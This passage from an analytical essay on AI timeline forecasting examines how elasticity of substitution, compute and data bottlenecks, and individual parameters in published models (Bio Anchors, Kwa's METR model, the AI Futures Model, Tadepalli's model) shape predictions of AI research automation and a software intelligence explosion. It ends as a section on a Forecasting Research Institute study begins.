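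"Most" allows exceptions. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. The figures still show that a developer could advance the frontier in 2026 with runs about 2,000 times smaller than those whose feasibility Epoch AI was examining for 2030, though they don't prove that the very best models are small.

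A cap on the size of pretraining runs delays developers less if they can reach a given capability through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan's comparison of models gives one reason to think they can. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's o3 had a higher (worse) loss than GPT-4.5, 0.902 against 0.876, but scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning.

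How much progress on one constraint should shift a timeline forecast depends on which constraint the forecaster expects to be last. In the example with waits of 2, 4 and 12 years, halving the average wait for algorithms from 12 years to 6 cuts the expected wait for all three from 13.2 years to 7.9, while halving the wait for compute saves about six weeks. Evidence that algorithms are improving quickly should therefore matter much more to people who expect missing ideas to hold AI back than to people who already thought the ideas would come.

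But Kaplan's figures describe gains that developers have already made. A sceptic can accept them and still hold that AGI needs a further idea that current improvements won't deliver, such as a way for models to keep learning on the job. The sceptic's estimate of the average wait for algorithms may then shrink only a little. The figures count more against a forecast in which progress stops because training runs can't get bigger.

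Compute also remains on the list. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier with runs of no more than 10^26 operations if its research keeps becoming more productive, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning. A shortage of chips could therefore delay the algorithms, as Ege Erdil's argument about experiments implies. The length of the delay would depend on how far more or better researchers can make up for fewer experiments.

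## Whether one input can make up for another

Developers can often make up for a shortage of one input with another. A company short of chips can hire researchers to design smaller experiments, and a company short of text can use computing power to generate more. A bottleneck binds fully only when no such replacement exists. Forecasts that date AGI by the slowest constraint assume that this is the case. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

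### From a strict minimum to free replacement

The standard formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. With two inputs, K and L, it gives output Y as

Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on K. If L becomes 1% cheaper relative to K, a firm that minimises its costs will use about σ% more L for each unit of K. "Constant" means that this response is the same whatever mix the firm starts from.

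As σ approaches 0, Y approaches the smaller of K and L, as in a recipe that needs one egg for every cup of flour. At σ = 1 the formula is undefined, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches K^a × L^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas function. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed supply of either one caps output. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and a firm could produce output with only one of them.

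Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and the firm starts with one unit of each, so output is 1. Then L grows while K stays fixed.

| σ | Output with 10 times as much L | Output with 1,000 times as much L | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

At σ = 0.5 both inner exponents are −1, so K contributes 0.5 and the tenfold L contributes 0.5/10, or 0.05. Output is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. As L grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2.

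When one input increases tenfold, output is 2.4 times as high at σ = 2 as at σ = 0.5. When it increases a thousandfold, output is more than 130 times as high. The value of σ therefore matters most when one input becomes far more abundant than the other, as many people expect research labour to become once AI can do research.

### Amdahl's law and weak links

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made a similar argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a fraction f of a job's running time can go s times faster and the rest can't, the whole job speeds up by

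1/((1 − f) + f/s)

which can never exceed 1/(1 − f). This is the CES function with σ = 0.5 and weights f and 1 − f. If coding takes half of a research project's time, AI that codes ten times faster speeds the project up 1.8 times, and AI that codes instantly speeds it up 2 times. If coding takes 90% of the time, the figures are 5.3 and 10, and at 99% they are 9.2 and 100.

So when coding is half the work, it hardly matters whether AI makes coding ten times faster or a thousand times faster. Learning that AI can also do most of the other half should change the forecast a lot.

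Growth economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies and call the slow tasks "weak links". Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide which calculations are worth doing.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model on this idea. Machines and people can replace each other within a task, but σ between tasks is below 1, so even infinite output of every task except one leaves total output no higher than the output of that one. Amdahl's formula takes f as given, but in this model firms hand more tasks to machines as machines improve. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023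 would not have happened, even with better machines for the tasks already automated.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, against a long-run American average of about 2%. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links are automated. Both results are preliminary, and the data on which tasks firms automated in which year come from queries to ChatGPT. The simulations also assume that σ is below 1, so they show what weak links would imply but don't test whether weak links exist.

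Someone who accepts this model can get a lot of good news about AI and barely change their forecast. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a commentary on Jones's essay, describes AI capabilities growing very fast while adding only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to weak links. But these are forecasts of income, and a weak link in construction or nursing does not delay an Automated Coder.

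### Can AI speed up AI research without more chips?

In AI research, the weak link may be the computing power used for experiments. Its importance is disputed in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI software while the supply of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Sceptics argue that progress in machine learning depends on experiments, and that millions of AI researchers could write these quickly but would then have to wait for chips to run them. They add that, because ideas get harder to find, a fixed number of experiments would yield slower and slower progress.

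Epoch AI put this argument in terms of σ, and Tom Davidson works through it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One study estimated σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7. If AI research is similar, with equal weights on labour and compute, then unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Estimates from across the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the maximum between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

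Davidson doubts that these estimates carry over to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. A critic can accept all of this and reply that it removes the evidence for a low σ without supplying any for a high one.

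Davidson also argues that σ rises as firms have more time to adjust. Long-run estimates tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms invent new methods that suit their new mix of inputs, as in the switching in Jones and Tonetti's model. Factories take years to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could do it in days or weeks. That is plausible for writing code and analysing results, but less clear for a training run that takes three months.

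A third reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supposedly fixed input grows too. Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, and that efficiency gains don't make these more numerous, because the largest runs use the same gains to become more capable. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for such experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, since the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This reply is strong if the world's total is the right measure, but weaker if a few leading companies make most of the progress, because their own supply of compute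 grew much faster than the world's.

Davidson puts most weight on two further points. First, researchers can look for whichever route to better AI uses the least compute, so the bottleneck has to block every route. Second, Davidson finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, because unlimited expert labour could do so much to shrink experiments, stop bad ones early and tune every part of the system. Davidson formed this second judgment partly by talking to AI researchers, and grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

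Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, and estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware. The effect of adding research labour varies widely within that range of σ. With a thousand times as much labour, progress speeds up 10 times at σ = 0.83 and 32 times at σ = 1. With 100,000 times as much, it speeds up 20 and 316 times respectively.

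### One dataset and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. They assume that the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where θ is a constant, F is a CES function of research compute and labour, φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. If σ is above 1, AI that can replace human researchers sets off an explosion when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. Ideas would then be getting easier to find so quickly that human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find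 fairly implausible.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a total of 27 company-years. If companies minimise costs, σ is the slope of the line relating the logarithm of compute per employee to the logarithm of the price of labour relative to compute. The estimated slope was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had responded by using far more of it per employee.

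Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption by replacing compute with the number of experiments a company can run at the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive over the decade because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

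The data give some support to the second version. If the first were correct, adding the size of the largest models to the equation should not have changed the slope, but it changed it enormously. This doesn't show that the second version is right, though, and one reason for doubt is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That makes the number of frontier-size experiments the same for every company in every year, even though they are trying to measure the effect of that number. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

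The estimate from the first version is uncertain too. It stayed well above 1 in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, but fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. Much of the wage data is also imputed from job postings and salary websites.

### An experiment that could decide

Better records of the same kind would still not show whether fixed compute puts a ceiling on output. Doubling research labour with compute fixed raises output by 40% at σ = 0.83, which implies a ceiling, and by 41% at σ = 1, which doesn't. No realistic dataset could tell these apart. A hundredfold increase in labour gives 6 times the output at σ = 0.83 and 10 times at σ = 1, a difference that researchers could hope to measure.

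The most direct test would be for an AI company to give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes this experiment, notes that it would be expensive, and suggests two cheaper substitutes. One is to vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, which would also make hundredfold differences practical. The other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Because the managers would be judging only doublings, their answers could reveal a σ near 0 but could not distinguish 0.83 from 1.

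Teams would also have to test their improvements on models of several sizes, because Whitfill and Wu's two answers differ on whether research needs more compute as the largest models grow. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed for this reason. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success.

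Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, treat the existing estimates of σ as inconclusive and look directly at the feedback loop, asking how much a more capable model raises research productivity. By their calculation, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from using Claude after an increase of about 16 points, or 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain per point may be lower. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing.

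A loop that passes the threshold can still stall. If a model needs two processes whose compute use adds up, and AI improves only one of them, the other limits total efficiency, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt.

### Whether data could be the bottleneck instead

Even if compute turns out to be replaceable, AI research could still run short of data. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson accepts that a lack of suitable data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, since there is plenty of data about coding but much less about, for example, choosing good research questions. But Davidson argues that once AI matches human researchers, data will slow the acceleration without stopping it.

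Davidson points out that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, and that researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. Data quality is a harder problem than quantity. Developers have improved their data largely by drawing on human knowledge, through filtering, expert demonstrations and exercises built from existing software. To surpass the best humans, AI would have to create better examples than any that exist. Similarly, today's models understand current machine learning methods because people have written millions of pages about them, but nobody will have written about a method that an AI has just invented.

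Davidson argues that both difficulties make every step harder by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. If successive generations of AI would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Davidson would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the length of the explosion. After the explosion, AI that learns from as few examples as a person does could pick up ordinary jobs quickly. If a thousand people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from.

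This depends on AI researchers finding a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples. That will probably take new paradigms, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, and optimists such as Davidson expect them to come quickly because human learning proves that it is possible. But human learning doesn't prove that AI can find a method by testing ideas inside a data centre. Chan and colleagues note that fields such as biology may have to rely on slow and costly feedback from the real world, whereas AI researchers can check their results quickly.

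The delay may also differ from step to step. If the three steps in the example took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long as they otherwise would, each would last 18 months and nothing would accelerate. The past trend may be a poor guide here, because part of it came from using up human knowledge. In support of this, Patel and Han ran experiments and attributed more of the efficiency gains since 2019 to better data than to better recipes. Davidson agrees that data quality may account for much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, but notes that data in many areas has been nearing the best human level for some time. If progress in those areas has not slowed, he argues, the effect is probably small.

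The most serious objection is that some algorithms help only in large models trained on a lot of data, so improvements of this kind would stop helping if compute stopped growing. Davidson classes this as a compute problem but concedes that it could block an explosion altogether. Davidson and James Tillman discuss the problem in Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), where the transformer, the design behind current language models, comes up as an example. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and only 1.5-fold at small scale, which is less than half as fast in logarithmic terms.

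Davidson estimates that halving the speed of algorithmic progress would halve r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Acceleration requires r to be above 1. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three branches of AI, so halving them gives 0.6 to 0.95, all below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues caution that companies may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for different algorithms. According to the podcast's description, most of the data that would settle the question is inside AI companies.

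### What sigma means for a crux

Suppose there is already ten times as much L as K, with equal weights as before. The table shows how much a forecaster's predicted output rises after learning that one of them will double.

| σ | Twice as much of the abundant input | Twice as much of the scarce input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 83% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 73% | 21% |

The lower σ is, the less a forecast should change in response to good news about an input that isn't scarce. Two people may agree that AI will soon supply plenty of research labour and that chips are the scarce input. If AI then becomes a much better programmer, the one who puts σ near 0.5 should hardly change their forecast, while the one who puts it near 1 should change it a lot. The first person has taken the news into account, and would respond strongly to a doubling of the chip supply.

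The same two people could disagree about σ itself, and how much that matters depends on how much they expect AI labour to grow. If it only doubles the research workforce, progress is 33% faster at σ = 0.5 and 41% faster at σ = 1. If it multiplies the workforce by a thousand, progress is 2 times as fast at σ = 0.5 and 32 times as fast at σ = 1.

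## How much one parameter moves published timeline models

If you change one input to a published timeline model and hold the others fixed, the forecast date usually moves by a year or two at most, but one or two inputs move it by five years or more. Which inputs matter depends on how widely the modeller lets each one vary, and modellers have misjudged those ranges before.

### Bio Anchors and one growth rate

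Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, the best-known AI timeline forecast of its day, put transformative AI in the 2050s. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such an AI, and how fast "effective compute" was growing, meaning the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The forecast date was when effective compute would reach the amount needed for training. Cotra estimated that amount by taking a weighted average of five guesses from biology, the "anchors", such as the computation in a human brain or in all animal brains over the course of evolution.

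Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that the choice of anchors, which many critics attacked, hardly mattered because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the date. The growth rate of effective compute mattered far more. Cotra expected it to be 3.6-fold a year, and it was about 10.7-fold. Most of that error came from algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% Cotra expected.

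A simplified version with constant growth rates shows why. If the gap is twelve orders of magnitude, the wait in years is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. By Cotra's figures, compute itself would grow about 2.8-fold a year, while the actual rate is 3.6-fold.

| Growth rates used | Compute | Efficiency | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as Cotra expected | 2.8× | 1.3× | 22 |
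| Only compute corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 18 |
| Only efficiency corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 12 |

Overestimating the compute requirement tenfold would add less than two years to the wait at Cotra's growth rate. The waits in the table are shorter than Cotra's own, so they are a guide to proportions only. John Crox got a similar result by rerunning a full model. When he put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Bio Anchors, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

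Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the least researched component. The estimate came mainly from one paper on image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't optimise for it directly as they can for a narrow benchmark. Later work found that the measured rate varies about tenfold with task difficulty and is faster for harder tasks.

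Cotra let readers change the inputs, but the forecast still gave under a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because it treated growth rates as single numbers rather than ranges. A sensitivity analysis can show that an input matters only if the modeller varies that input far enough.

### Kwa's eight inputs

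Bio Anchors also left out AI's own contribution to AI research. Thomas Kwa's model, published in February 2026 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, includes it and still needs only eight inputs. Software efficiency S grows at the rate

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where L is human research labour, C is compute and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI handles 90% of tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how much harder software is to improve as it gets better.

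The fraction f follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute, C × S. The curve's steepness depends on 1/v, which Kwa calls automation slowness and gives a range of 1.5 to 4.2. When 1/v is 3.6, for example, raising f from 50% to 73% takes 37 times as much effective compute.

The median date for 99% automation is late 2032. To see which inputs drive it, Kwa fixed each one in turn and drew the others from their ranges. The result is the median date a forecaster should give after settling that one question. Only automation slowness and β moved the date much. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its 0.3 to 1 range, gave 2034. Automation slowness had to exceed 3.6 to push the date to 2036. Kwa concluded that a date after 2036 would need both slow automation and steep diminishing returns.

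A rough calculation shows why automation slowness matters so much. Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. Starting from the middle of that range, reaching 99% takes about 2,000 times as much effective compute if slowness is 1.5, and 2 billion times as much if it is 4.2. Kwa's starting conditions have effective compute growing about 13-fold a year. At that pace, the smaller increase would take 3 years and the larger 8.4. With slowness in the middle of its range, starting from 25% instead of 50% adds only 1.2 years.

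Diminishing returns slow software's growth as software improves. If research output stays constant, a tenfold improvement in software halves its growth rate when β is 0.3 and cuts it to a tenth when β is 1.

People who disagree about the labour share, α/(α + ζ), can still give nearly the same date in this model, as long as they agree that compute will keep growing. The share determines whether AI's research labour or the supply of chips drives progress, and it ranges from 0.12 to 0.35. By late 2032, on Kwa's assumptions, hiring and automation have multiplied the human labour on each remaining task by roughly 700, and compute has grown roughly 250-fold. Research output then rises about 160-fold with the lowest labour share and 200-fold with the highest. If compute had stayed fixed, the same two shares would have given 2-fold and 8-fold increases.

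Kwa's sensitivity analysis doesn't test that last condition. The model has ranges for six inputs, but only one path each for human labour and compute. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Kwa says progress could "hit a wall" if growth in compute and staff slowed around 2030, researchers found no new architectures, and companies ran out of useful new things to spend on. Because Kwa didn't vary the compute path, the analysis doesn't show how much a shortage of money or electricity would change the forecast.

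Kwa describes the parameter ranges as educated guesses and the model as about 15 hours' work. The model probably can't be tested against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025. Some assumptions are deliberately cautious, such as that AI never reaches full automation and that abundant output on one task can't replace output on another. But treating labour and compute as inputs with σ equal to 1 leads to earlier dates.

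### The shape of one trend

Kwa's model is a reaction to the AI Futures Project's much larger *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has 33 parameters. The larger model has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, ending with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, fully automated research drives AI towards superintelligence. Compute for experiments limits how much each stage speeds up the next.

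The December 2025 version relied on METR's time horizon to date the first stage. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The modellers had to guess what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier or harder than the last. Kwa found that the second input, called the doubling difficulty growth factor, could alone move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

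The next table shows how one number can do that. It starts from a horizon of one working day and a first doubling that takes five months, and leaves out the rest of the model.

| Each doubling takes | Years to a one-month horizon | Years to a 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| The same time | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| 10% more time than the last | 2.2 | 12.6 |

The growth factor hardly matters if the Automated Coder needs only a one-month horizon, but it matters a great deal if the required horizon is 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, described both possibilities as open. The effect of the required horizon also depends on the growth factor, since moving the requirement from a month to 100 years adds less than two years in the first row and more than ten in the last.

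The trend's speed and shape interact in the same way. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, replacing the accelerating trend with a purely exponential one delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, brought the exponential forecast back to 2030.

The evidence on the shape of the trend is weak. Kokotajlo preferred an accelerating trend on theoretical grounds. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite, but a horizon with a constant doubling time always stays finite. The horizon had also grown faster since 2024. But progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and Kokotajlo thought the more likely cause was a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that companies could not sustain. If so, the recent data provide little evidence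 about the growth factor.

Changes to the model's structure had effects of similar size. The AI Futures Project compared the December version with its predecessor, using Eli Lifland's settings and a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder. The date moved five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. A smaller boost from partly automated research added about two years. New parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and counting experiment compute as an input added about one year each. No single change accounts for most of the shift, which is large because all four delayed the date.

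### Three anchors that agree

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two ways to work out how capable an Automated Coder must be. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In a simplified version, the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

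The effect of changing each of these three numbers separately is easy to calculate. The alternative values in the table all come from evidence the forecasters discuss.

| Change to one estimate | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4, as in a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | April 2030 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.5 months, as the staff surveys suggest | November 2027 |
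| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |

Uncertainty about the finish line, which could add decades under the time-horizon method, now adds four months. The most important question is now present uplift, which companies could measure with a controlled trial. The forecasters still don't know how hard each doubling of the time horizon will be, but they switched to a measure for which that matters much less.

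In the full model, the time-horizon, uplift and revenue anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck by this and became somewhat more confident. The agreement carries some weight because the anchors draw on different kinds of data, and a serious flaw in METR's task suite would not affect company accounts. Because the dates are similar, someone who trusts only one of the three anchors has little reason to change the date.

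However, each anchor supplies only the level of capability that the Automated Coder requires. The rest of the model, which is the same for all three anchors, determines when AI reaches that level. It includes the projected growth of compute and staff, the returns to research and the limits on experiments. If compute grows more slowly than projected, all three dates move later. According to the AI Futures Project, the forecasters had not updated the compute and staff projections since December, and Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had since come to expect more investment than those projections imply. The model also treats progress on data as proportional to progress on algorithms. Lifland thinks that modelling data separately would probably push the date back a little, and the agreement among the three anchors is not evidence against that.

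The same people chose the parameters for all three anchors, which is another reason the anchors are not independent. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of the simplified uplift model before setting the uplift parameters. The three forecasters' medians, after their adjustments to the model, still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

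### Two returns, and the smaller one governs

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether a software intelligence explosion would occur and calculates each input's share of the variance.

In this model, AI's contribution to research depends on its capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and its efficiency, which is the research output it gets from a unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. An explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

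Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return, counted in doublings like Davidson's r. For efficiency, the thing that doubles is the supply of AI labour. For capability, it is the ceiling that the human-only tasks place on research. The two returns are

r_E = g_ν / g_R  and  r_C = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

The growth rates are g_ν for efficiency, g_R for research staff and g_h for time horizons. The share of time-horizon growth that comes from software is s, and k describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At the central value of k, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The slowest-constraint rule applies to rates as well as dates. Progress keeps accelerating only if r_E and r_C are both above one, so a large surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other.

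Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Efficiency is the smaller return in 80% of draws, and the central estimate is so close to one that lowering it by about 6% would prevent the explosion. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws, slightly more than the 48% expected if they were independent (56% × 85%), because growth in research staff appears in both formulas and makes them correlated.

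The inputs differ greatly in how much uncertainty they account for.

| Input learned exactly | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 11% |
| Spread of task lengths (k) | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 1% |
| Time-horizon growth | 0% |
| All inputs except efficiency growth, together | 24% |

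The single-input shares add up to 61%, and the other 39% comes from interactions between inputs. About 8 of those 39 points involve only the five less influential inputs, since learning all five removes 24% of the uncertainty while their separate shares sum to 16%. The remaining 31 points come from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs. Someone who learned the five first would still have 76% of the original uncertainty on average, and learning efficiency growth would then remove the rest.

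Whether staff growth affects that condition depends on how fast efficiency grows. Staff growth ranges from 0.64 to 1.15 in Tadepalli's units, where 0.69 means doubling every year. If efficiency grows at its central rate of 0.92, the efficiency return is 1.44 with slow staff growth, which meets the condition, and 0.80 with fast staff growth, which doesn't. If efficiency grows at the top of its range, 2.02, the condition holds for any staff growth in the range, and at the bottom, 0.42, it always fails.

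An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. In the fastest fifth, efficiency always grows faster than staff, so the draws without an explosion all fail on the capability side.

The 2% share for σ is surprising given how much people have debated it. In this model, σ affects only the capability return, which is usually well above the level an explosion requires. Even at σ = 0, the central estimates of the other inputs give a capability return of about 1.35. Two people who put σ at opposite ends of the range from 0 to 0.83 would therefore usually agree on whether the explosion occurs. But this σ describes how easily AI labour replaces human labour across research tasks. The bigger dispute is about compute for experiments, which Tadepalli leaves out of the model and calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.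 The low share therefore doesn't make that dispute unimportant.

Time-horizon growth has a share of zero. It enters only the capability return, and its range is narrow. But the shape of the same trend moved the AI Futures Model's forecast by two decades, so a parameter's importance in one model is a poor guide to its importance in another.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span published evidence, and Tadepalli does not present it as the probability of an explosion. That evidence is noisy and comes from past AI development. The model also omits gains from AI whose judgement about research surpasses that of the best people, and it does not apply once AI does all of the research. Each variance share depends on the same ranges, so an input that the modeller gives a narrow range will seem unimportant even if little is known about it.

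Tadepalli combines four estimates of yearly efficiency growth, 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, giving half the weight to the first. The result is a central value of 0.92 with a range of 0.42 to 2.02, and the lowest estimate is far outside that range. The method averages the uncertainty reported for each estimate but adds none for the disagreement between them. A range wide enough to include 0.09 would lower the 49% and probably make efficiency growth account for even more of the uncertainty.

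The estimate of 0.09 comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on models getting bigger, and only a 2.6-fold gain over the period did not. Anyone who thinks scale-dependent improvements would stop once compute stopped growing has a reason to use 0.09. That value puts the efficiency return at about 0.1, which rules out the explosion whatever the other five inputs are.

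## How far forecasters have moved on single questions

A model's date follows from its inputs, but people also hold dates for reasons they never put into a formula. Two kinds of record show how much single answers affect people's dates. Researchers have asked forecasters in advance how far particular answers would move their dates, and a few forecasters have published dates often enough for readers to see how they changed.

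### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts in the field. The other eleven were concerned experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

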